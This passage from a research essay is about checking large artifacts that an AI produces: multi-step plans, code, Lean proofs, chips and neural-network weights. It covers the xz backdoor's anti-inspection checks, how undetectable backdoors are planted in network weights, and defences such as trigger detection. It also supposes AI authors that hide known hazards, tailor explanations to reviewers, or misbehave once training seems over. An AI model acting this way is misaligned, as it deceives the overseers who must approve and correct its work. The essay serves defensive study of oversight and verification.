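- Step 6 fits the main inlet pipe with a valve that closes whenever mains power fails, so that the plant can't flood while its pumps are off.
- Step 15 cools the emergency generator with water from the inlet pipe, just beyond the valve, which saves the cost of a separate cooling system.

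Each step is sensible on its own. But when mains power fails, the valve closes and the generator starts without cooling water, overheats after twenty minutes and stops, leaving the plant without power. If the engineers test the generator while mains power is on, it runs perfectly because the valve is open. If they test the valve, it closes as it should. These tests miss the fault because a real power cut triggers it.

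An engineer who judges the twenty steps one at a time will approve them all, but the steps make only 190 pairs. At fifteen minutes a pair, one person could consider every pair in about six working days, and AI critics could do it much faster. If a critic reports that step 6 cuts off the water that step 15 needs, an engineer can confirm it from the plan in minutes. Drexler, Christiano and Leike are right about this version of the plan. Drexler's rule about explanations also helps, because under it the company should send back a step 15 that says only "provide suitable cooling".

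Suppose instead that step 4 uses a new sealant and step 17 a new disinfectant, and that the two react so slowly that the seals fail after eight years. The reviewers can study this pair for as long as they like and see nothing wrong, because nobody outside the AI knows about the reaction. Yudkowsky worries about this version. More reviewers will help only if one of them knows the chemistry or thinks of running an experiment. The AI may know about the reaction and not mention it, as in the fusion scenario.

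The company might ask the AI to prove that its plan is safe, and receive 190 short arguments, each explaining why a different pair of steps won't interfere with each other. Suppose one argument is false, and an engineer would need a month of laboratory work to recognise that. If the company can check only 19 arguments, chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of picking the false one. It would have to check 181 to have a 95% chance. A rival AI may be fairly sure from experience that plants like this one fail early, but if it can't identify which steps interfere, its warning will sound much like the doubts a critic could raise about any long plan.

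### What reviewers gain when a plan can't change

Reviewers can study a fixed plan for a year, and step 15 will stay the same no matter how they examine it. But an AI agent running the plant might notice that someone was asking about the cooling system and offer a reassuring explanation.

The company can also give exactly the same text to several reviewers who don't talk to each other, including some from rival firms and some AI systems with different training. If two of them disagree about what step 15 will do, the company knows to examine that step. With an adaptive adviser, two reviewers might disagree only because it had told them different things.

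People can also carry out part of a plan and check whether it works. Once the valve and the generator are in place, but before the plant supplies anyone, the engineers can cut the mains power for an hour. This would expose the cooling problem even if nobody had suspected it, whereas a ten-minute test would miss it. The company could also ask for predictions in the plan, such as how hot the generator should be after each hour, and stop if the measurements don't match. The author can't revise those predictions after seeing the results, so an early mismatch is good evidence that it has misunderstood something.

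Testing a plan by carrying out part of it has limits. A one-hour test won't reveal that seals will fail after eight years, although engineers who suspected the sealant could heat samples to speed up the reaction. Some steps also can't be undone, such as publishing the design of a fusion generator. Keeping the plan's text unchanged gives reviewers time to acquire knowledge they lack, but they first have to realise that something is missing.

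All of this depends on the plan being complete. Suppose step 12 tells the builders to send their soil measurements to the AI and follow its instructions. By approving the plan, the reviewers also approve instructions they haven't seen. The plan then puts an AI agent in charge, and when the agent writes those instructions, it may know what the builders have found, what the reviewers worried about and how much money the company has already spent.

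The company can instead ask for the choices in advance. For example, the builders would use a slab if the clay is less than four metres deep and piles if it is deeper, and they would have to stop if they found anything else. Reviewers can check each branch before work starts. Drexler's scheme relies on revising plans as results come in, so it offers the same protection only if the company reviews each revision as a new plan before anyone acts on it.

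## What happens when an artifact is too large to review?

Reviewers can consider all 190 pairs of steps in a twenty-step plan in about a week. A program with 10,000 functions has about 50 million pairs, and few teams have time even to read each function on its own. A trigger can therefore go unnoticed in a perfectly readable line because nobody reads that line.

### How long reading takes

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied how review speed affects what reviewers find. They used two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, that programmers had written and reviewed themselves. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or less worked well, but even at that speed the programmers found only a little over half of the defects in their code. A case study on the software site CMCrossroads gives limits of 500 lines an hour and 400 lines per review.

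Reviewing a million lines of code at 200 to 400 lines an hour takes 2,500 to 5,000 hours. Reviewers tire after about an hour, so if one person can manage two good hours a day, the review would take that person between five and eleven years.

AI systems can write code much faster than people can review it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of a mathematical proof in 24 days. Keeping up with them would have required 2,200 to 4,500 people to review code for two hours every day.

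The table applies the same arithmetic to other artifacts. The sizes of xz (a compression library) and Wireshark (a network traffic analyser) come from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The other three artifacts are proofs that AI wrote in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The length of the Fermat proof comes from Anthropic, and the length of the Riemann proof comes from *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times.

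| Artifact | Lines | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|
| xz | 41,000 | 100–205 |
| Wireshark | 4.9 million | 12,000–25,000 |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 33,000–65,000 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | 43,000–85,000 |
| Axiom's proof | 43.1 million | 108,000–216,000 |

People also leave shorter code unread. Zhang and colleagues describe a team of security researchers who "vibe-coded" over 90% of their system, a term that usually means letting an AI write the code and accepting it with little or no review.

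### A backdoor in open text

Many Linux systems include xz, and anyone can download its source code, which one person could read in three to five weeks of full-time work. Even so, its official releases contained a backdoor from late February 2024, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), and nobody reported it until 29 March.

Freund (2024) found the xz backdoor because he noticed a delay in ssh, the program that lets people log in to a computer remotely, not because he was reviewing xz. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he reports that failed logins on his test system took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Ssh doesn't use xz directly, but several versions of Linux had modified ssh to work with another component that does, so someone reviewing ssh would have had little reason to look at xz.

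Reading all the source code in the public repository would probably not have exposed the backdoor either. Most of the backdoor was in two compressed files that looked like test data for the library, although Freund noted that no test in the first bad release used them. The line that started to unpack them was in the release files but not in the repository.

The backdoor also checked for signs of inspection. It stayed inactive unless ssh had started in the usual way for a server, and it could detect some debugging tools. Its author had fixed these checks in advance, so Freund could exploit them. Setting one variable made the backdoor dormant and cut the running time of a command from half a second to a hundredth of a second. He recorded the processor's path through the code with the backdoor active and with it dormant, and looked for where the two paths diverged. An adaptive agent might have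 noticed the comparison and behaved the same way both times.

Freund found the backdoor before most versions of Linux had adopted the bad releases. This was partly luck, because the delay he noticed came from a slow search through the computer's memory, and he might have missed a more efficient one.

### AI reviewers

AI systems may be able to review artifacts that are too large for people to read in full. The best public test of this is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched 24 open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on past flaws.

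DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of the search at $359,000 for 54 million lines of code, or about $6,600 per million. At $100 an hour, human reviewers would cost $250,000 to $500,000 per million lines.

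Most of the systems combined two methods. The older one, *fuzzing*, runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. The newer one has a language model read the code, pick out suspicious places and write an input that should trigger the flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing alone, and it found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

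Six of the seven systems found flaws that fuzzing had missed, between 7 and 16 each. Reaching many of these flaws required meeting a condition that random inputs almost never satisfy, such as a calculation that has to come out right or data that has to be correctly compressed. A model can read the condition and work out an input that meets it, which is the kind of help an inspector needs to find a rare trigger.

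Every system missed some of the flaws. Two of these required an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the models' small mistakes added up from step to step. In a library for reading PDF files, an easily reached endless loop kept stopping the fuzzers before they could get to flaws deeper in the code. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, and some systems discarded it because they had tried the input once.

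Most teams' systems were right more than 80% of the time when they submitted an input that was supposed to trigger a flaw, but one team's system was right only 62% of the time. False alarms of this kind are easy to deal with, because anyone can run the input and see what happens.

Warnings that came without such an input were harder to judge. The organisers sent out 13 warnings like those from conventional code-scanning tools, of which eight were real and five were false. The best system judged 10 correctly. Its score is weak evidence of good judgement, because a system that called every warning real would have got eight right.

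Repairs can introduce new problems. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents repair the planted flaws. Experts then reviewed the repairs that passed all the automatic tests, and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs only hid the symptom, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. The two most accurate of the competition's high-scoring systems still got 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong. These agents used models from 2025, and today's are much better, but the company still has to inspect a program again after it is repaired.

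The 86% detection rate probably doesn't carry over to the gate program. Most of the planted flaws led to something a computer can easily recognise as wrong, such as a crash or access to a forbidden file. A gate program that opens the gate on the wrong day doesn't crash, and it is supposed to open the gate on other days, so the inspector has to know when the gate should stay shut. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors, but three of these contained the word "flag" and were easy to remove once found. No system repaired a better-disguised one.

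According to Cybersecurity Dive, several finalists have since applied their systems to widely used open-source software, although efforts to reach critical infrastructure operators are still at an early stage. General-purpose models are finding flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean that the security firm found while trying out code review with GPT-5.6. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. One success isn't enough to tell how many flaws the model missed or how many false alarms it raised.

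### Better inspectors, same artifact

A finished artifact stays the same while the tools for inspecting it improve. In the August 2024 semifinal of DARPA's challenge, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws, compared with 86% a year later. The two rounds used different flaws, so better tools may not explain all of the difference. But a company that kept a program from 2024 could have searched it again in 2025 with much better tools, and the program's author could have done nothing to prevent it.

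Suppose the water company has its gate program inspected every autumn from 2027 to 2030, before the trigger date of 1 March 2031. The inspectors' chances of finding the hidden condition are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 96%. If each year's inspectors find everything that earlier ones would have found and a little more, the chance is 80%. Both are far higher than the 20% chance from a single inspection in 2027.

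This helps only if the inspectors look before the trigger comes. If the author had chosen 1 March 2028 as the trigger date, the company would have had only the first inspection before it. Pandya exposed the time-delayed database packages in 2025, well before their trigger dates. Researchers worked out what Fast16 did about twenty years after it was written, too late to help any engineer whose results it had falsified.

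A clever author will therefore choose a trigger that comes soon after the acceptance tests. The company can respond by running the new program for a year or two with a mechanical stop on the gate while it repeats the inspections.

Attackers' tools improve too. If a program contains an accidental flaw that outsiders can exploit, leaving it in service unchanged gives them more time to find it. The company has to keep an exact copy for its inspectors and be ready to replace the program. Some hidden content may stay unreadable indefinitely, even to better inspectors, as the encrypted payload in the Gauss malware has since 2012.

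### Proofs that a computer can check

An inspector may not have to read a large artifact if its author can prove that it is sound. In a language like Lean, the author writes an exact statement and then a proof of it in tiny steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. It will therefore catch a false step in an obfuscated argument, even if the proof is millions of lines long and its author is completely untrustworthy.

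Axiom's project on the classification of finite simple groups shows how much a check like this can find in work that experts have already read. The classification is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents the new version, in which the kernel has checked every logical step.

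Translating the proof into Lean exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 places where the new proof had to depart notably from the published one.

The most serious problem was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the agents found a counterexample to a key claim in a 1986 proof of this theorem. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification to prove a new theorem that closes the gap. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true, although the published proof was wrong. The error had been in print for 40 years, even though experts in the field read each other's work closely.

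The same method works for programs. The statement to prove might be that the gate never opens more than halfway while the water is below the danger mark, whatever the date or inputs. A proof of this rules out every trigger for that failure, so nobody has to guess what the trigger might be. No one can prove this for the earlier program that opens the gate for anyone who can factor a 617-digit number, because the statement is false for that program.

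There is good evidence that such proofs prevent real errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed random programs to widely used compilers and found more than 325 bugs. They also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler whose makers had proved most of it correct, and found errors only in the parts without a proof.

The main obstacle to proving that software meets its specification used to be the amount of human work required. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, but it took them about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. AI agents that can write nearly two million lines of proof a day should greatly reduce that work.

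### What a proof leaves open

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement is the right one to prove. Suppose the water company asks only for a proof that the gate opens whenever the water is above the danger mark. The program that also opens it on 1 March 2031 passes, because the company forgot to say when the gate must stay shut.

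AI systems can exploit such mistakes without intending to deceive. According to the mathematician John Baez, an AI called Aristotle found a trivial proof for one of Paul Erdős's open problems because someone had made an error when translating the problem into formal language. The proof was correct for the mistranslated statement, so the kernel accepted it.

When a proof is too long to read, people can concentrate on the statement it proves. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. The physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" the AI's 1,147-page written proof.

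The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. A specification for a reservoir gate would be longer, since it has to cover ice, stuck sensors and power cuts, and one for a large system might run to thousands of pages. The inspector could not review a specification that long, which is little better than being unable to review the program. The company can at least test the specification for gaps by planting faults in the program. If someone adds a line that opens the gate at midnight and the proof still succeeds, the specification is missing a rule.

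The explanation people read may also differ from what the computer has checked. OpenAI published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, as a written paper with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, show that the two don't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But it is a mistake to trust the paper because the computer accepted the Lean code. The water company would make the same mistake if it relied on a clear description of its gate program when the proof was about something slightly different.

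Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because none can resolve the ambiguities in all of them. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out success in particular cases, so a few engineers can still agree on what one page of rules for a gate means.

The checking software can also have faults. Trail of Bits found one in Lean, in a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one character at an extremely distant position, the function returned an empty text according to Lean's logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole original text. This contradiction allowed the firm to "prove" any statement, and it produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

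The false proof relied on an optional shortcut that trusts the compiled program, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean shows that shortcut when asked to list the proof's assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that Claude's proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions, which don't include the shortcut. An inspector should always check the list of assumptions. It also helps to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share the same fault.

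### Refusing what can't be checked

Linux already refuses to run eBPF programs that it can't confirm are safe. These small programs run inside the core of the operating system and do jobs such as filtering network traffic. A fault in one could crash the whole machine or expose its data, so a part of Linux called the *verifier* examines each program before it runs.

The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the values each variable could have. It rejects the program if any path might read memory outside the permitted area or might never end. For example, if a program reads the byte at position *i* of a 60-byte message, it must first check that *i* is less than 60. If the verifier examines a million instructions without finishing, it also rejects the program.

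When the verifier rejects a safe program, the author often has to add a check that a person can see is unnecessary. In return, nobody has to read a program that passes to know that it won't misuse memory, as long as the verifier is sound. But at a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine by exploiting a mistake in how the verifier calculated the possible range of certain numbers.

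The verifier's rules cover a program's safety but not its purpose, so a traffic filter that works properly for its first million messages and then blocks everything would pass. The water company needs its own rules about the gate, but it can copy the general approach. It could refuse programs that fetch instructions from elsewhere or create new code as they run, and limit programs to 2,000 lines, which one person can read in five to ten hours.

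### Comparison with a trusted reference

An inspector who has a trusted version of an artifact can look for differences and ignore the rest. Many chip makers need this kind of comparison because they send their designs to another company's factory, where someone could add a hidden circuit, and a modern chip has far too many parts to examine one by one.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips from different manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, so the files no longer matched the finished chips. The other team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used a program to compare the images with the files.

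The program found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, whose details are the hardest to photograph. The program also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to check by hand.

Some changes may not show up in such images. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes one that alters the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts electricity but leaves the wiring and visible shapes as they were. The paper shows how this could make a chip's random numbers predictable to an attacker while the chip still passed its own tests. Other researchers later found a way to make such changes visible under a microscope.

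A comparison can reveal only what someone changed after making the reference. If an AI designed the chip and included the hidden circuit from the start, the finished chip will match the design. Comparing the xz release files with the public repository would also have missed most of the backdoor, because the compressed files that contained it were in both places. The comparison would have turned up the extra line that started the attack, but people were used to seeing differences because releases normally contain some extra files.

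The most useful thing to compare a large artifact with may be an earlier version that people have already reviewed. In DARPA's challenge, some tasks gave the systems a whole project to search, and others gave them only a recent change to it. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, which a person could review in a day. The systems did well on the tasks that gave only a change, where they found 15 of the 22 flaws that they caught and fuzzing alone missed. The water company could start with a small gate program that its engineers have read in full, and then accept only short changes to it. An author could still spread a hidden failure over several changes that each look harmless, so the engineers would occasionally have to reread the whole program.

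The company could also keep its old controller running beside the new one and sound an alarm when the two disagree about the gate. This would catch a planted failure as soon as it began, whatever the trigger, as long as the old controller didn't share it. The comparison is less reliable for catching accidental mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than chance would explain, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

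## Can a failure in trained weights be impossible to detect in principle?

Engineers can compare a new program with an old one by reading both, but nobody can read the weights of a neural network in this way, and retraining may change every one of them. Suppose the author delivers the gate controller as a network with a million weights. The engineers have the complete file, it will never change, and they can calculate what the network will do for any set of readings. But no single weight stands for a date or a gate, and each decision depends on a great many weights. The network may therefore contain nothing like the suspicious line in the program that opened the gate for anyone who could factor a 617-digit number.

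Cryptographers have proved that the weights of some specially built networks can contain a backdoor that no inspector can detect in a reasonable time, even with better tools for reading weights. The proof assumes that certain problems that cryptography relies on are hard to solve. Nobody has proved the same for networks trained in the usual way, and an inspector can sometimes defend against a backdoor without detecting it in the weights.

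### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The network does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has a secret way of changing any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

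A backdoor counts as undetectable if no polynomial-time method can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability, because an inspector with the weights and the training data can still run every black-box test.

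Black-box undetectability is possible for any network. The method uses a *digital signature*, the technique that lets a phone check that an update comes from the phone's maker. The signer's private key can produce a valid signature for any message, and nobody can forge one without it. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key.

1. The author takes a finished network and adds a part that treats each input as a message followed by a signature. The low-order digits of the application serve as the signature.
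2. If the signature is valid, the added part overrides the network's answer.
3. Otherwise, the network answers as before.

Even an inspector who can read the weights would have to forge a signature to find one input on which the new network differs from the original. But that inspector can see the signature check itself, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes as easy to discover. The bank is in the same position as the engineers with the 617-digit number: it can't set off the backdoor, but it can reject the network.

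Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the network's author can prevent the bank from erasing the backdoor through further training. They convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a bank that tried to train the network further would find that it didn't change, which would itself look suspicious.

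### A secret in the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features, a simple design with one hidden layer. Each unit in the layer multiplies the inputs by its own random weights, adds the results together with a random offset, and takes the cosine. Training never changes these random weights and sets only how much each cosine counts towards a final sum. A positive sum means "approve" and a negative sum means "refuse".

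1. The dishonest author chooses a secret list of numbers, one for each input.
2. The author draws the hidden layer's weights from a distribution that looks random but fits the secret. Adding the secret to any input moves every cosine along by about half a cycle.
3. The author trains the rest of the network honestly, on the bank's own data.
4. To reverse a decision, the author adds the secret to the application.

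A cosine a tenth of the way through its cycle equals 0.81, and half a cycle later it equals −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

An inspector who knew the secret could confirm the pattern at once. Without it, the inspector must decide whether a long list of random-looking numbers has a regular pattern along one unknown direction, perhaps among hundreds of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a proof that this is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newest encryption standards depend on similar problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks built from ReLUs, very common units that output zero whenever their sum is negative. This version's security depends on a different problem, *planted clique*, which is to find a large group of mutual acquaintances that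 someone has added to a random social network.

A dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so it could still prove to the bank that it ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. To prevent the tampering, the bank could choose the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is secure as long as one server is honest. This works when the bank is buying only computing time, but it is much harder to arrange when the company also contributes the expertise and decides how to train the network.

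The secret is also easy to work out. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to any other application. The signature method doesn't have this weakness, because each message needs a new signature.

### Extensions to larger networks

Few companies would buy a network with a single layer of random cosines, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training, and compress the input to fewer numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

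Their backdoor is a secret change that its author can add to any input, such as a picture, while the network's output stays almost the same. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage in telling the backdoored weights from honestly trained ones, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses more.

This is possible because honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Nobody can find such pairs in a reasonable time without a secret, which a dishonest author chooses together with the random layer. The main difference between an honest author's network and a dishonest author's network is what the author knows. The weights have nearly the same distribution in both, so inspecting them reveals very little difference.

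Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in the earlier construction with random cosines. People without the secret can efficiently find input changes that fool the network even better than those made with the secret. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage.

*Obfuscation* is a more general way to hide a backdoor. It rewrites a program so that the program does the same job but is very hard to understand. Theorists use a precisely defined form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient method can tell which one it was.

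*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that an author can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a network trained by any method, as long as honest authors also obfuscate their networks before delivery. An honest company might obfuscate its networks to protect trade secrets. A buyer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical.

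For ordinary trained networks, it is hard even to state what a proof of undetectability would have to show. A failure is undetectable if the weights containing it can't be distinguished from honest weights. Mathematicians can precisely describe honest weights that come from a random number generator, but nobody has such a description of the weights that training produces. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in modern image classifiers and conjecture, without proof, that detecting them is infeasible. They also criticise a proof of undetectability by Choudhary and colleagues, which compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has had random noise added to its weights, whereas an inspector would want to compare it with the clean network itself.

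### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The water company may not need to know whether its network has a backdoor. It would be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives and ignore the network's answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function *f* from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
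2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can see the whole function.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

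max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

The 1/2 is what the defender gets by guessing. The symbol Θ means "within a constant factor of". VC is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "open the gate if the water is above some level" have dimension 1. They can give either answer for one water level, but for two levels, none of them can open the gate at the lower one and keep it shut at the higher one.

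For a class with dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, Christiano and colleagues' method wins about 98% of the time. If the backdoor can affect one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. Random trials are unlikely to find a rare trigger, but its rarity helps this defender because a class of limited flexibility has few functions that agree almost everywhere and still differ at a randomly chosen point, and those few look strange.

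The defender exploits this by predicting what a normal function would answer:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs, about 200,000 in the example, and label them with the suspect function's own answers. The chance that the sample includes any input that the backdoor affects is at most about one in five.
2. Use the sample to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat this with many fresh samples and take a majority vote.
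4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

In general, the best prediction method takes exponential time. If the class is easy to learn from examples, an ordinary learning algorithm can replace that method, which makes the whole defence fast. Large neural networks are a bad case for both speed and dimension. A network with billions of weights can have a dimension in the billions, so even a one-in-a-billion backdoor might be too common for the theorem to help.

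#### Decision trees and general circuits

Some classes allow a much faster defence. A decision tree asks one yes-or-no question after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A uniformly random input has a one in 2^30 chance of reaching any particular leaf that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million therefore reaches a leaf that deep.

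Suppose the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2^60. The trigger follows one path in the honest tree and another in the backdoored tree, and every input that satisfies both paths gets the wrong answer. The two paths must therefore contain at least 60 questions in total, or the backdoor would affect too many inputs. Because the trigger is random, its path in the honest tree is almost certainly shorter than 30 questions, so its path in the backdoored tree must be longer than 30. The defender can therefore catch the trigger by counting the questions on each input's path and raising the alarm at 30.

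Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They would like to see more mechanistic defences, but looking for parts of a logical formula that almost never become active, a natural idea, fails. Thomas Read found a formula with exactly one trigger in which every part receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defender would have to know how to rewrite it.

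No fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any short computation, if indistinguishability obfuscation and *one-way functions* exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker can make a "punctured" key that works for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the answer there. Now compare three obfuscated programs:

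- Program A computes every answer with the full key.
- Program B uses the punctured key and has the right answer for the trigger written in.
- Program C is the same as B, but with the wrong answer written in.

The defender can't tell A, the honest function, from C, the backdoored one, even if they know the trigger. A and B always give the same answers, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. B and C differ in one answer, but without the full key, either answer looks random.

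Neural networks can imitate circuits, so no fast defence can work for every possible network either. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction. They find it more plausible that training could produce weights obfuscated in a looser sense. But a defender who had watched the training might then know enough to find the trigger, just as anyone with the full key could easily find it in the proof.

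The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. Otherwise, the attacker could choose the honest function and the trigger together so that the honest and backdoored cases look alike. The requirement fails for a saboteur who wants the gate to open on 1 March 2031, and for an AI that misbehaves whenever it sees signs that its training is over. Christiano and colleagues designed the game with such an AI in mind, but they acknowledge that the game doesn't fit that case.

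### Backdoors that come from training data

In the constructions so far, the author controls the random numbers, the weights or the function itself. Many attackers can only *poison* the training data, by slipping in examples that teach the network to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that such attackers can't get the protection that cryptography gives.

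Kaneko considers the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule might be "the text contains these three words" or far more complicated. The attacker labels, say, 10,000 examples according to the rule and trains the network on them. If the attack works, the network also responds correctly to triggers that were not among the examples, so it has learned the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can then run the same training and get a network that recognises the triggers equally well.

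The defender can therefore learn any rule that is easy enough for the network to learn, and the attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is as hard to learn as a cipher. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models classified 85–93% correctly. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret multiplier, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy then stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's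 models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

This doesn't contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues or Christiano and colleagues, because poisoners never choose the random numbers or the function directly. The theorem also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, so it doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised.

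The most important assumption in practice is that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko stresses that having the weights doesn't provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by keeping triggers rare. Examples might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from an investigation after it has done harm. The water company would have none before the first disaster. If the only trigger is a single date, anyone with an example of it already knows the date, so the theorem assumes what the defender needs to find out. The theorem therefore rules out one reason why reconstruction might be impossible, but the defender still has to find a first trigger.

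### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An inspector might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The approach comes from *self-correcting programs*, mentioned briefly in the discussion of program checking.

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts six-digit numbers, and its results wrap round like a car's odometer, so that 999,999 + 1 gives 0. P is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. One of them is 20 + 30. To get the right answer without asking for 20 + 30 directly:

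1. Pick a random six-digit number, say 700,057.
2. Ask P for 20 + 700,057, which should give 700,077.
3. Ask P for 30 − 700,057, which wraps round to 299,973.
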